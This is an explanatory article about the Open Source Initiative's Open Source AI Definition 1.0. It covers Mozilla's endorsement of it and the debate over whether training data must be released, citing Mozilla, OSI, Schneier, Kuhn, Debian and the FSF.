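# Mozilla's endorsement of the Open Source AI Definition 1.0

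## What does the Open Source AI Definition require, and how was it written?

On 28 October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US non-profit, released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, a standard for deciding which AI systems count as open source. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, had backed a draft in August and was among the institutions that endorsed the final text. Disagreement over the Definition was mostly about data, because it requires developers to describe a system's training data in detail but not always to release it.

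OSI, founded in 1998, maintains the Open Source Definition for software and approves the licences that meet it. This work builds on the free software movement's older idea of four freedoms: anyone may use a program for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. Someone who has only the compiled program, the form a machine runs, may be legally allowed to change it but have no practical way to do so. The software definition therefore also requires the source code, in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program".

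For the Linux kernel, that form is the source code, which people write, read and edit, and which a compiler turns into a working program. AI models have no human-written form, as OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* points out. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A developer who wants to change a model can train the existing weights further on new material, which requires none of the original data, or alter the data and training code and start again, which requires nearly everything used to build the original. Which of these is "preferred" depends on the change, and the software rule doesn't settle it.

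### What a developer must release

The text the board adopted, printed in its minutes (Open Source Initiative, 2024), applies the four freedoms to AI almost unchanged. Under the definition, exercising them requires access to the preferred form, which has three parts for machine-learning systems.

The first requirement is data information, which means that a developer must disclose enough about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must fully describe all the data, even data it cannot share. The description must cover the data's origin, scope and characteristics, and how it was obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or available from third parties, free or for a fee, and state where to get it.

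The definition also requires the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* (the FAQ) gives the organisation's reason for requiring training code when the software definition never required a compiler: compilers are standardised and training code is not, so nobody can rework a model without the training code.

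The remaining part is the parameters, meaning the weights and other configuration settings. Code must have an OSI-approved licence, while parameters and data information need only OSI-approved "terms". OSI chose the looser word because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers weights, and some other legal instrument might be suitable. Developers may require modified versions to stay under the same terms.

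The definition sets the same requirements whether a developer releases a whole system, a model or only the weights. Weights therefore cannot be called "open source" without the data information and code behind them. An open-weight model is not open source just because anyone can download its weights. A licence that forbids harmful uses also fails to meet the definition, which requires the freedom to use the system for any purpose.

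The data clause went through several versions. Draft 0.0.6, from March 2024, required "sufficiently detailed information on how the system was trained" without stating what the detail had to be sufficient for. In *The data requirement*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative (OSI) forum, a participant objected that this was only a transparency rule in words borrowed from the EU's AI Act, and suggested tying it to a purpose. By draft 0.0.9, the first one Mozilla backed, the information had to be enough for a skilled person to recreate a substantially equivalent system "using the same or similar data". Version 1.0 drops that last phrase and replaces "recreate" with "build". In its FAQ, OSI explains "skilled person" as someone with the knowledge and competence for the task, but it offers no test for the harder term, "substantially equivalent".

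### Describing data and sharing it

In the FAQ, OSI sorts training data into four classes by what the law allows, and accepts all four in an open-source system. The FAQ's requirements for these classes differ slightly from the Definition's.

| Class | What it covers | Duty in the FAQ | Duty in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, keep, modify and reshare | Share it | Describe it; if it is publicly available, list it and where to get it |
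| Public | Data that others can inspect for as long as it stays available | Disclose it, with full details of where to get it | Describe it; list it and where to get it |
| Obtainable | Data that others can acquire, possibly for a fee | Disclose it, with full details of where to get it | Describe it; list it and where to get it |
| Unshareable | Data that the developer cannot share for explainable reasons, such as personal information | Describe it closely enough for others to build a similar dataset | Describe it |

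OSI compares obtainable data to a part that someone building an open hardware design has to buy. Web pages move and disappear, so a list of links to public data can become useless within a few years, which is partly why the description is included. For unshareable data, OSI gives the example of a hospital, which should be able to read the description and assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

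OSI's FAQ and the Definition differ on open data. In the FAQ, OSI writes that open data "must be shared" and counts "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form. The Definition includes neither statement and requires a description of the data and two lists.

Before releasing version 1.0, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) admitted that it had failed to make a basic requirement clear: "if you can share the data you must." It made this admission in *The Open Source AI Definition RC1 is available for comments*, its October 2024 announcement of the first release candidate, and promised to seek better wording for the second. According to *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC2 is available for comments*, the second candidate changed "detailed" to "complete" in the data clause's requirement for a description, and harmonised some terms. Neither that candidate nor version 1.0 includes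 a duty to share data.

If a company keeps private a dataset it has the right to publish, its model is not open source under the FAQ, but it can qualify under the Definition if the company describes the data completely and well enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent. The board's resolution adopted the Definition but not the FAQ, so the weaker requirement appears to apply. Outside lawyers have read it that way. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) reports that the Definition does not require developers to provide training data.

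The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) official Checklist for reviewers doesn't settle whether a compliant system must release its shareable data. OSI lists datasets in the table of required components, but adds that when a system comes without them, reviewers must "extrapolate" from the other data documents, such as a research paper or technical report. That advice would be pointless if releasing shareable data were always required.

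### The deadline and the component vote

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began work on the question in 2022. In early 2023 it proposed a drafting process to partner organisations. The process would resemble the one used for version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a widely used free software licence, and would run through 2024 and finish in 2025. By OSI's account, the partners unanimously thought this too slow. They feared that "open source AI" would become a generic phrase in the meantime, and that EU regulators would write their own definition without consulting them. OSI's board then set a deadline of October 2024. It also required the Definition to have support from developers, deployers, end users and the people whom AI decisions affect, and to come with examples of existing systems that complied.

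The demand for examples made any strict data rule harder to adopt. In the forum discussion of the later vote, one participant noted that even Pythia, a language model built as an open science project, would fail a rule requiring openly licensed data, because its published dataset contains works without open licences. A definition that no language model met would have failed the board's condition, or nearly failed it.

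Workshops in 2023 settled the wording of the freedoms, but the discussion then stalled over data. To restart it, OSI and Do Big Good, a consultancy it had hired to run the process, set up four working groups in early 2024, each on a different system. Pythia and BLOOM were both open-science models, but Pythia had a permissive licence and BLOOM a restrictive one. Meta's Llama 2 was a commercial model with a restrictive licence and limited scientific detail. OpenCV, a computer-vision library, represented machine learning outside generative AI. Members took a list of components from the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, a scheme for grading how much of a model its developer has released, and voted on whether people need each component to use, study, modify or share the system.

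Mer Joyce of Do Big Good added up the votes and ranked the components by how far each was above or below the average. Joyce's *Report on working group recommendations* (2024) lists training and inference code, model architecture, parameters and supporting libraries as "required", and data preprocessing code as "likely required". It lists training datasets one category lower, as "maybe required", along with testing datasets, usage documentation and the research paper.

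For draft 0.0.6, OSI drew its line just above the "maybe" group, which left datasets out. When a forum member asked why in March 2024, OSI replied that there was "a pretty big drop-off" in the votes at that point, so it felt like a reasonable place. But in its later report, OSI described the line as arbitrary, drawn to set up a hypothesis for testing.

The vote count behind the ranking was also wrong. In its September 2024 forum thread *We heard you*, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) gave the total for training datasets as 20 votes. A participant posting as samj recounted from the groups' own reports and got 28. The Llama 2 group could cast votes of minus one, which the other three groups could not, and OSI had subtracted these from the combined total. Nick replied for OSI in the thread, confirming that the recount was correct and apologising.

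OSI maintains in its report that a new tabulation without the negative votes gave "the same results". That seems narrowly right on samj's figures. The average component drew a little under 20 votes, so the threshold for "likely required", one and a half times the average, was about 29, and training datasets had 28. The drop-off looks modest, since preprocessing code, the lowest-ranked component above the threshold, had 35. Of the 28 votes for datasets, 15 concerned the freedom to study a system and only six concerned the freedom to modify it. Stefano Maffulli, OSI's executive director, conceded in the thread that the vote had produced no consensus on datasets, only a working hypothesis.

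### Thirteen systems

The hypothesis was that a definition that did not require training datasets would include Pythia but exclude Llama, Grok and Phi. Pythia mattered because its dataset, the Pile, had gone offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. The Pile appears to be legal to share in Japan, and its status in the EU is unclear. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) asked whether, if datasets were compulsory, Pythia would be open source only in Japan, and whether it would have lost its status on the day the Pile came down. OSI also raised federated learning, in which a model is trained on data that stays with its various holders, so there is no single dataset to release.

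Volunteers reviewed 13 systems whose makers described them as open, mostly in May 2024. OSI reported these results:

- Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (the Allen Institute for AI), Amber and CrystalCoder (both from LLM360) and T5 (Google) passed.
- BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would pass if their developers changed the licence.
- Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (xAI), Phi-2 (Microsoft) and Mixtral (Mistral) failed.

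The lists do not fully match the 13 systems assigned to reviewers. StarCoder2 has a result but was not assigned, while Arctic, OpenCV and Viking were assigned but have no reported result. Falcon also changed category. OSI had earlier written that it would fail under any licence because its developer did not share data information.

Most of the volunteer reviewers never finished their reviews. Joyce's *Initial Report on Definition Validation* (2024) describes them searching code repositories, blog posts and technical reports for the legal document attached to each component, and leaving many spreadsheet cells blank. Reviews went better when a system's creators took part, which is a problem for an independent check. LLM360 certified itself, and three of Pythia's four reviewers worked at EleutherAI.

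The exercise is weaker evidence than the list of passing systems suggests. Reviewers worked from drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, before OSI added the word "complete" to the code and data requirements. Nobody tried to rebuild a model from its data information, although a forum participant had asked for this, even if only with a toy model. Maffulli observed that the developers who released their training and data-processing code had also released their datasets, so a rule requiring datasets would have sorted these systems in much the same way, apart from the legal trouble with the Pile. Reviewers saw almost no developers who withheld their data but described it well, which is the case the data rule exists for.

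Because of the missing paperwork, OSI decided to continue approving licences and other legal terms, as it does for software, but not to certify individual AI systems. It describes the pass list as a learning exercise, not a certification. Approving the licence on a description of training data does not establish whether the description is "sufficiently detailed", which is a technical question. OSI's release announcement (Open Source Initiative, 2024) left such judgements to "community-led, open and public evaluations".

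Data remained the most contentious part of the draft to the end. On 10 and 11 October 2024, OSI gathered 18 specialists in Paris to work out how developers should design, license and govern training datasets. The resulting white paper, which Open Future (2025) published the following January, recommends shared governance of data that ranges from fully open to restricted. OSI had decided beforehand not to delay the Definition for the white paper, and the board members present in Raleigh, North Carolina, approved version 1.0 without dissent on 27 October 2024.

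## What did Mozilla endorse, and why?

Mozilla endorsed the Definition twice, and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) changed the text in between. Mozilla first endorsed it in a blog post, *Celebrating an important step forward for open source AI*, on 22 August 2024, the day OSI published draft 0.0.9. The second endorsement came on 28 October, when OSI released version 1.0 with a supporting statement from Ayah Bdeir, who led Mozilla's AI strategy (Open Source Initiative, 2024). OSI listed the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit that owns the company behind Firefox, among the "deployers" endorsing the launch, alongside SUSE and the Eclipse Foundation. This listing helped meet a formal condition set by OSI's board, which required support from deployers.

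In October, Bdeir was still quoting the Open Source Initiative's August draft, *Open Source AI Definition draft v. 0.0.9*. She described a rule under which a skilled person can "recreate" an equivalent system "using the same or similar data", but the Initiative had already dropped both phrases in its first release candidate. Her statement also leaves out several larger changes between that draft and the final text.

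| | Draft 0.0.9 (August) | Version 1.0 (October) |
|---|---|---|
| What a skilled person must be able to do | "Recreate" a substantially equivalent system "using the same or similar data" | "Build" a substantially equivalent system |
| Details about the data | Origin, scope, selection, labelling and cleaning, given as examples | A complete description and two lists of where to get data, all compulsory |
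| Code | The source code for training and running the system | The complete source code, fully specifying the data processing and the training |
| Terms for the data information | Licences that comply with the Open Source Definition | "OSI-approved terms" |

The wording that Bdeir quoted makes little difference to what Mozilla endorsed. Under both the draft and version 1.0, a developer can keep its training data private. The draft stated openly that people could rebuild a system with substitute data. Version 1.0 doesn't, but it still accepts systems with unshareable data, which outsiders could rebuild only with substitutes. "Build" also fits better with the stated aim of the Open Source Initiative (OSI). In *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC1 is available for comments*, OSI wrote that open source has never aimed at reproducibility. It wants people to be able to "fork" a system, which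 means studying it and turning it into one that behaves differently.

The other changes matter more, because version 1.0 requires developers to disclose information about their data that the draft gave only as examples. Mozilla therefore endorsed a stricter text than the one it had praised in August. Bdeir's main claim, that the Definition requires more than many supposedly open models provide, is truer of version 1.0 than of the draft she quoted. But a developer who relied on her sentence to comply would miss the two lists.

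### Mozilla's reasons

In its August post, Mozilla wrote that open-source AI lacked a shared definition, which should set out what developers must share and on what terms. Without one, Mozilla expected companies to call products open source when they weren't, civil society groups to go without the components they need for testing, and policymakers to write rules that missed the complexities. In Tech Brew's *A new definition of open-source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024), Bdeir said she wanted upcoming regulations to be able "to point to an objective metric" instead of accepting a company's own label for its system.

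That is also why Mozilla liked a yes-or-no test. Software either meets the Open Source Definition or doesn't, and OSI kept this form for AI. Mozilla acknowledged that it was "just one of several approaches", and the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework uses grades instead. Mozilla argued that a binary definition offers precision to developers, advocates and regulators. The argument seems strongest for regulators, since a law that grants an exemption has to specify which systems qualify, and a scale leaves open which grade is enough. The drawback is that a binary test doesn't distinguish near misses from closed systems. BLOOM fell short in OSI's review only because of its licence, but it gets the same result as a model that nobody outside the company can download.

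Mozilla also wanted a tool against openwashing, which it called "quite rampant". It cited Meta's Llama 3, an "open-ish" model and one of the models promoted as leading open source options without contributing to the commons. The previous generation, Llama 2, had failed OSI's review. But OSI does not certify individual systems, so the Definition can discourage openwashing only if other people apply it publicly and object when a company misuses the term "open source".

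Mozilla credited the draft with covering other components, documentation and licensing as well as model weights. A standard that covered only weights would give little reason to object to Llama, whose weights are available to download. Mozilla traced this broader approach to the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness in AI that it had organised with Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics. On this view, outsiders need the training code and an account of the data, as well as the weights, to work out why a model behaves as it does.

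The remaining reason concerns the training data, which Bdeir called the most "hotly debated" part of the draft. Developers train on material they may have no right to redistribute, and she argued that publishing it could expose them to legal risk. Requiring them to release every dataset would therefore shut out what Mozilla called "a significant amount of otherwise open source AI development". In October she said that insisting on an "ideologically pristine kind of gold standard" that no model builder would meet "could end up backfiring".

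Bdeir didn't explain how a full-data standard would backfire. Presumably developers with no hope of earning the label would have little reason to disclose anything beyond the weights, and companies would keep using the term as they pleased. She also claimed that no builder would meet such a standard, but some developers had already published their datasets, although Pythia's shows that publishing a dataset doesn't mean having clear rights to it. Her argument would still hold if the standard excluded most, rather than all, of the developers who were otherwise willing to be open.

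### What Mozilla held back

Mozilla never presented the data clause as settled. In August it called the clause "an initial attempt to wrestle with" a complex issue, accepted that some people would disagree with it, and said the Definition would need refinement over time. In October, Bdeir called the clause a "starting point" and allowed that it "may not be a perfect place to be". The Open Source Initiative keeps a running list of endorsers, where many supporters left a paragraph of praise. The entry for Mozilla gives only its name and Bdeir's, so these reservations don't appear there.

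Mitchell Baker, then executive chair of Mozilla's board, discussed the endorsement in February 2025 at FOSDEM, an annual open source conference in Brussels. In *What FLOSS means in the AI world* (Baker, 2025), she said that Mozilla had endorsed OSI's text while "understanding the data problem". She called the opposing view, that openness must include the data, a "good position" with a "totally logical rationale". The practical view, she said, was that almost none of the datasets in actual use were open.

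An audience member then asked how anyone could call a model open without knowing what was inside it. Baker, speaking for herself and not for Mozilla, said she hoped that a definition that didn't require data would prove to be "a moment in time", and that the community could reach a stricter requirement later. She suggested reproducibility as a practical test, and said that to reproduce a model "you need the data". OSI had rejected that test four months earlier, so on this point Baker was closer to the Definition's critics than to OSI.

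Baker's hope and Mozilla's official position both assume that the data rule suits a period in which open datasets are scarce. Mozilla made this clear in its August post, where it followed its defence of the rule with a promise to "change this state of play" by making such datasets more common. If Mozilla succeeded, its main argument for leaving the data out would weaken.

### Mozilla's part in the drafting

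Mozilla had been involved in OSI's work on open source AI for two years before it endorsed the definition. Mark Surman, its president, spoke on one of OSI's first panels about open source and AI, on 20 October 2022. OSI lists the Columbia Convening, held in New York on 29 February 2024, among the events of the drafting period. According to Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness*, OSI based its account of an AI system's components on detailed analyses by the Linux Foundation and Mozilla. Maximilian Gantz of the Mozilla Foundation attended the data workshop in Paris in October 2024, and Open Future credits him as a co-designer of the resulting white paper.

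According to the affiliations that OSI published, nobody from Mozilla sat in the four working groups that voted on components or reviewed any of the 13 systems. Mozilla seems to have influenced the Definition through the earlier analysis of what an AI system consists of. Still, when Mozilla praised the "community-driven process" in August, it was assessing work it had contributed to. After the release, OSI named Mozilla among the organisations with which it had begun discussing how to evaluate systems against the Definition.

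### Making open datasets common

The dataset work began before the endorsement. On 11 June 2024, Mozilla and EleutherAI, the non-profit lab behind Pythia, brought 30 scholars and practitioners to Amsterdam to agree on how to build openly licensed datasets for training language models. According to Mozilla, the participants came from open source startups, non-profit AI labs and civil society organisations, and later wrote a paper together.

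That paper, *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, gives Bdeir's argument some support. It reports that nobody had yet trained a large-scale model on open-access or public-domain data alone. The obstacles it names are mostly practical: ownership and licence records are unreliable, digitising printed material is expensive, and sorting out the rights takes both legal and technical expertise. Money and organisation could reduce these problems, which is consistent with Mozilla's view that the shortage might be temporary.

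The Open Source Initiative's *What should open source AI aspire to be?* describes the framework from the Amsterdam meeting as combining reproducibility and documentation with "flexible governance giving contributors control". Those aims can conflict, which complicates the goal of openness. People who control their data may decide that only some users should have it, or only for some purposes, and a dataset with such conditions is not one that anyone may copy and reshare.

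Mozilla has projects on both sides of this. Common Voice collects speech from volunteers and is expanding from scripted sentences to spontaneous talk. Mozilla's *A Vision for AI and Data* calls it the largest open source dataset for training voice AI. The newer Mozilla Data Collective is a marketplace where Mozilla wants developers to find properly licensed, clearly sourced data, and the people who supply it to keep a say in its use and a share of its value. Surman has described the aim as a "Wikipedia for ethical training data", according to RTTNews' *Mozilla aims to bring openness and user control to the AI era*.

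The comparison with Wikipedia is imperfect because anyone may copy and reuse Wikipedia's text. If a community on the marketplace charges for its recordings or restricts their reuse, the recordings become what OSI calls obtainable data. A developer could lawfully train on them and would have to list where to get them, but could not necessarily publish them with the model. The Data Collective may therefore help considerably with consent and lawful sourcing, but do less to advance the stricter definition that Baker hoped for.

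### Sam Johnston's criticism

On 22 December 2024 Sam Johnston accused Mozilla of betraying its Manifesto, the principles it has used to guide its decisions for almost 20 years. According to an automated summary of his post, Best of AI's *A Forgotten Manifesto* (2024), Johnston argued that the Manifesto commits Mozilla to openness and transparency, and that without the training data nobody can check a model for bias or security problems, or study and modify it properly. He concluded that Mozilla should stop supporting the Definition and back one that requires training data. He also objected to OSI's process, which he considered opaque and too favourable to commercial interests.

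*GPT-4o*, from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, collects four chatbots' readings of the post. It adds that Johnston went through the Manifesto principle by principle. He compared models released without their data to sterile genetically modified seeds. A developer can adjust such a model but can't rebuild it from scratch, just as a farmer can plant the seeds but can't breed from the crop.

Best of AI's summary overstates the case when it describes the Definition as excluding data transparency. Version 1.0 lets developers withhold training data but requires a complete description of all of it. The charge of contradiction also assumes that training data is the source code of an AI system, a premise that isn't in the Manifesto. When Mozilla applied the Manifesto to AI in its January 2026 strategy, *Owners, not renters*, it singled out human agency, decentralisation and open source, and a balance between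 commercial and public benefit. Whether the endorsement conflicts with the commitment to open source depends on whether one accepts Johnston's premise. Mozilla's published reasons don't address that premise, because they concern what developers can practically and lawfully do.

Those reasons address part of the criticism, since a developer can't legally publish material it has no right to distribute. But they don't justify withholding a dataset that the developer owns outright, which version 1.0 also appears to allow. Neither the August post nor Bdeir's statements defend this permission, and it is the point on which Johnston's case against Mozilla is hardest to answer. A rule that developers must share whatever data they lawfully can would have addressed Mozilla's legal concern and much of Johnston's complaint. OSI said in October that it had meant to impose such a rule, but then left it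 out of the text.

The evidence for his complaint about the process is mixed. Mozilla praised the process in August, before a forum discussion in September revealed that only the Llama 2 working group could cast negative votes. Bdeir's October statement doesn't mention this discrepancy, though OSI maintains that removing those votes didn't change the results. But a process captured by commercial interests should have produced results more favorable to the companies, and Llama 2 failed even though two Meta employees were in its working group.

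Baker's FOSDEM talk six weeks later did not mention Johnston, but it can be read as a reply. She recalled that the early Mozilla licence had a copyright clause meant to protect individual developers, who rarely own patents. No other project had such a clause, and it made Mozilla's code harder to combine with other people's. Baker eventually gave it up for compatibility, a decision she called painful. She expected open source AI to need similar compromises among people who disagree about what freedom requires. This explains how Mozilla could endorse the data rule while thinking it imperfect, but it doesn't show that the compromise was a good one.

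### How Mozilla has used the term since

Mozilla endorsed the Definition partly to stop others from misusing the term "open source AI", but has often used the term more loosely than the Definition allows. OSI's list of endorsers contains names and optional statements, and does not set rules for how endorsers use the term.

Mozilla's leaders began using "open source" loosely almost at once. Around the time of the August post, Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press asked Surman about the state of open source AI (Hendrix, 2024, *A Conversation with Mark Surman, President of Mozilla*). The first reason for hope that Surman named was Llama, the model family that Mozilla's post had just used to illustrate openwashing. At FOSDEM, Baker said that Llama had been the biggest asset in open AI for 18 months or more, though she wondered aloud whether Meta was an ally. She also described DeepSeek's model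 as open source because of its MIT licence and said it "looks pretty open", but the Definition requires more than a permissive licence on the weights.

Mozilla's strategic plan, which sets targets for 2028, uses the words in a similar way. Taggart Tech, a blog hostile to Mozilla's turn towards AI, quotes a passage on threats to the plan, one of which is that "Big tech / China stop releasing open models" and no public "open source frontier models" emerge to replace them. Taggart Tech takes this to mean that Mozilla's open source AI is really Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama, which are all open-weight models. That reading is fair for this passage, since the models Mozilla fears losing come from large American and Chinese companies.

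In *Owners, not renters*, Mozilla refers to "open source AI" throughout the strategy without mentioning the Definition or saying which models qualify. Some of its goals resemble the Definition's. Mozilla wants data standards that let people know where training data came from and who has rights to it, and models that people can inspect. Elsewhere, Mozilla's test is whether an organisation can run a model on its own hardware and adapt it, which open weights already allow.

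Mozilla's products follow the practical test. Mozilla.ai, Mozilla's AI company, is building any-suite, a set of tools meant to make open AI as easy to use as a single call to a commercial provider. One of the tools lets developers switch between language models according to performance and cost. Llamafile, an earlier Mozilla project, packs a language model into a single file that runs on an ordinary computer. Both projects are useful for open-weight models, and Mozilla doesn't mention compliance with the Definition when describing them. This isn't improper, since the maker of a tool for running models doesn't have to police what people call them, but it does little to give the Definition influence in the market.

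Mozilla's leaders know the difference between open source and open weight models. Pahwa's *Mozilla President Mark Surman on what "open-source AI" really means* covers an interview with Surman in which models such as Llama and Qwen are said to fall short of the traditional open source standard because their training processes and data remain hidden. TWiT, a technology podcast network, says the distinction came up repeatedly in an episode with Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer. Its summary of the episode treats "open source" as requiring fully transparent training data, but groups "open source (and open weight)" models together when comparing them with closed ones.

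Surman (2026) mixes the two senses most clearly in *Mozilla President*, a June 2026 Fortune article urging middle-sized powers such as Canada and the EU to invest in open source AI. The article cites a study by the investment firm a16z and OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, in which "open-source models" rose from 1–2% of usage in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025. That figure almost certainly includes open-weight models, because the systems that passed OSI's review, such as Pythia, OLMo and T5, are research models, and they and others like them are very unlikely to have handled that much of the traffic.

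Surman then says that open source AI lets governments and companies own the infrastructure they build on, and that "anyone can look under the hood". Open weights largely make that ownership possible, because a government can run a downloaded model on its own machines. To look under the hood, people need the training code and an account of the data. Mozilla cited both as a reason for endorsing the Definition, but many of the models in Surman's statistic do not provide them.

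## Can AI be open source without its training data?

The answer depends largely on which of the four freedoms matters most. People can run and adapt a model without seeing its training data, but they can't fully study it, and they can rebuild it only if they can gather similar data. OSI built the Definition around what people need to modify a system, while most of its critics care more about studying and reproducing one.

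### Is training data source code?

In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the Definition "terrible" because it allows secret training data. He argued that a neural network's training data is its source code, since "it's how the model gets programmed". If he is right, a model without its data is like a program without its source, which the definition of open source software already excludes. A commenter under his post likened weights to machine code and said that publishing them is like giving away any other binary.

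In its FAQ, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) calls it a misunderstanding to equate training data with source code, because a model acquires its behaviour in training, often in ways its makers can't predict or reliably repeat. OSI adds that people who want to change a trained model don't necessarily use the original data.

This is a good reply on modification. Developers routinely train existing weights further, but hardly anyone changes a program by editing its machine code. The working groups' votes also fit OSI's view, since few of the votes for training datasets concerned modification. But more than half concerned study, and Schneier's analogy is stronger there. A researcher checking whether a model has memorised the answers to a test, for instance, would want to search the training data for them. OSI itself accepts that the data is important for studying a model.

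Stefano Maffulli replied for OSI in the comments. He denied that the Definition allows secret data and wrote that a developer must release "all the data that one can legally share". He then quoted the data clause, which does not require this. He had a stronger case against Schneier's other charge, that the Definition allows secret "mechanisms", because version 1.0 requires the complete training code.

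The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) still lists "the complete training data" among the requirements and allows detailed information instead only "when distribution isn't possible".

### Reproducing a system

Bradley Kuhn works for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US non-profit that supports free software projects. Three days after the definition's release, he objected in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (2024) that the public cannot reproduce the scientific process behind a system whose training data is missing. He blamed this on OSI's insistence on a definition that some existing system could meet.

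OSI answers, correctly, that its software definition doesn't require reproducibility either. Some software projects offer reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the source gets an identical program, but they do so by choice. Still, the comparison makes the Definition look better than it is. Source code includes everything the programmers wrote, so a rebuilt program should do the same job even if the files differ slightly, whereas someone with only data information has to collect the training data again. Another of Schneier's commenters pointed out that some developers gathered their data by dubious methods, and wished others "good luck with building your own by the same methods".

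OSI also argues that outsiders can use the data information to leave out the non-public data and train a new system on the rest. This would produce a useful fork, but it wouldn't let anyone check how the original system came to behave as it does.

Kuhn considered publicly available, freely licensed training sets the ideal, but wrote that he didn't yet know whether they were the only acceptable answer. He expected the question to take at least a decade to settle. He objected more firmly that OSI had published a definition too early. The software definition came out at least twelve years after companies had adopted free programs such as the GNU C Compiler, and it drew on guidelines that another group, Debian, had already developed. In 2024, OSI had only a handful of generative systems to examine. Kuhn thought it should have issued "recommendations" first and called the result a definition later.

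OSI had hurried to get ahead of companies and EU regulators, but Kuhn pointed out that OSI has no trademark on "open source" and so couldn't stop Meta from using the term. He also predicted that the rule would be nearly impossible for OSI to tighten once organisations relied on it. Recommendations would have been easier to revise but would have given regulators less to cite.

### Debian and the Free Software Foundation

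OSI based its definition of open source software on the Free Software Guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution. When a Debian developer raised concerns about the second release candidate of the AI definition, Charles Plessy agreed in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* and worried that "free" and "open source" would diverge in meaning. Debian could call itself "free and open source" because the two terms had covered nearly the same software. If that changed, he wanted Debian to side with freedom and perhaps stop calling itself open source.

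Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records a formal proposal that Mo Zhou made to the project in April 2025. Under it, an AI model released without its original training data or training program would not satisfy the Debian Free Software Guidelines, whatever its licence. An appendix noted that such a model might still meet version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition. Zhou later withdrew the proposal.

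Debian's developers did not all agree with Zhou. In a mailing-list thread, *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), Stefano Zacchiroli wrote that he considered non-open data "less nasty" than non-free code. Another participant observed that Debian is unusual in demanding that everything it distributes be free. Many other distributions apply their rules only to executable code and will ship, for example, a game with restrictively licensed artwork. Zhou and Zacchiroli had both been in OSI's Llama 2 working group, and Zacchiroli endorsed the Definition.

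The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which maintains the definition of free software, took the stricter side. It wrote in its newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024), that a machine-learning application is free only if its software is free and its training data and related scripts respect the four freedoms. In its slides for the 2025 FOSDEM conference, the FSF added that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as adjust it.

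The FSF also says in those slides that the non-software parts of a model have "no equivalent of 'source code'". It therefore agrees with OSI against Schneier on the source code analogy, but still wants the data because people need it to study and change the system. Rejecting the analogy does not answer that demand. The FSF still held this position in April 2026, when it counted "complete training inputs" among the things users need to control their computing, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

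### A hospital's diagnostic model

OSI's best argument for not requiring the release of training data comes from medicine. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their records without agreeing to let it publish them. If a hospital used such records to train a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, it could not call the model open source under a rule that required releasing all the training data. To use the label, it would have to train another model on records that patients had agreed to make public, probably a much smaller set.

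| What outsiders can do | Full-data rule (second model) | The Definition (original model) | Weights alone (original model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Run a model trained on fewer patients | Run the model for any purpose | Run it as far as the licence allows |
| Inspect | Read every record, label and line of code | Read the code and a full description of the records | Test the model on their own X-rays |
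| Rebuild | Repeat the training, given enough computing power | Train an equivalent if they hold similar records | Nothing to rebuild from |
| Change | Adjust the weights, or correct the data and retrain | Adjust the weights, or retrain on their own records | Adjust the weights, if the licence allows |

Suppose a second hospital finds that the model misses pneumonia in children. With weights alone, it can measure the problem and train the model further on children's X-rays, but it has to guess at the cause. Under the Definition, it can read in the data description that the original records came only from adults, add its own young patients' records and retrain from the beginning. It still couldn't find X-rays that the first hospital had labelled wrongly. A university with no patients could read the same description but would have nothing to train on.

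Releasing weights is also risky, because models can leak parts of their training data. A hospital that mustn't publish its records would have to check for this before releasing a model trained on them, whether or not it called the model open source.

Schneier granted that OSI "has a point" about medical data and suggested calling such models "open weights". That would give a hospital that discloses its code and describes its records the same label as a company that does neither. The medical case is also difficult for the FSF. FOSS Force, an open source news site, quotes the FSF's rule that all training data must be free, but the FSF accepts that a developer can have legitimate reasons to withhold some.

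The hospital's problem justifies an exception only for data that a developer may not share.

### Developers who released their data

Mozilla's Ayah Bdeir had argued that no model builder would meet a full-data standard. Whether she was right depends on whether the standard requires developers only to release their training data or also to have an open licence for everything in it. Several have released their data without having open licences for all of it.

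OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), is the best-known example. AI2 trained the first version on Dolma, a published collection of about three trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), mostly from the web. AI2 put an open licence on the collection, but it couldn't license pages that other people wrote. AI2 trained a larger version, OLMo 2 32B, on up to six trillion tokens, and reported in March 2025 that it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, on a set of academic benchmarks.

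The Open Source Initiative describes OLMo as trained "entirely on open datasets". But under the categories in its own FAQ, much of that data is public rather than open, because people can inspect it but don't clearly have the right to reshare it. The Free Software Foundation's rule would probably exclude OLMo for the same reason.

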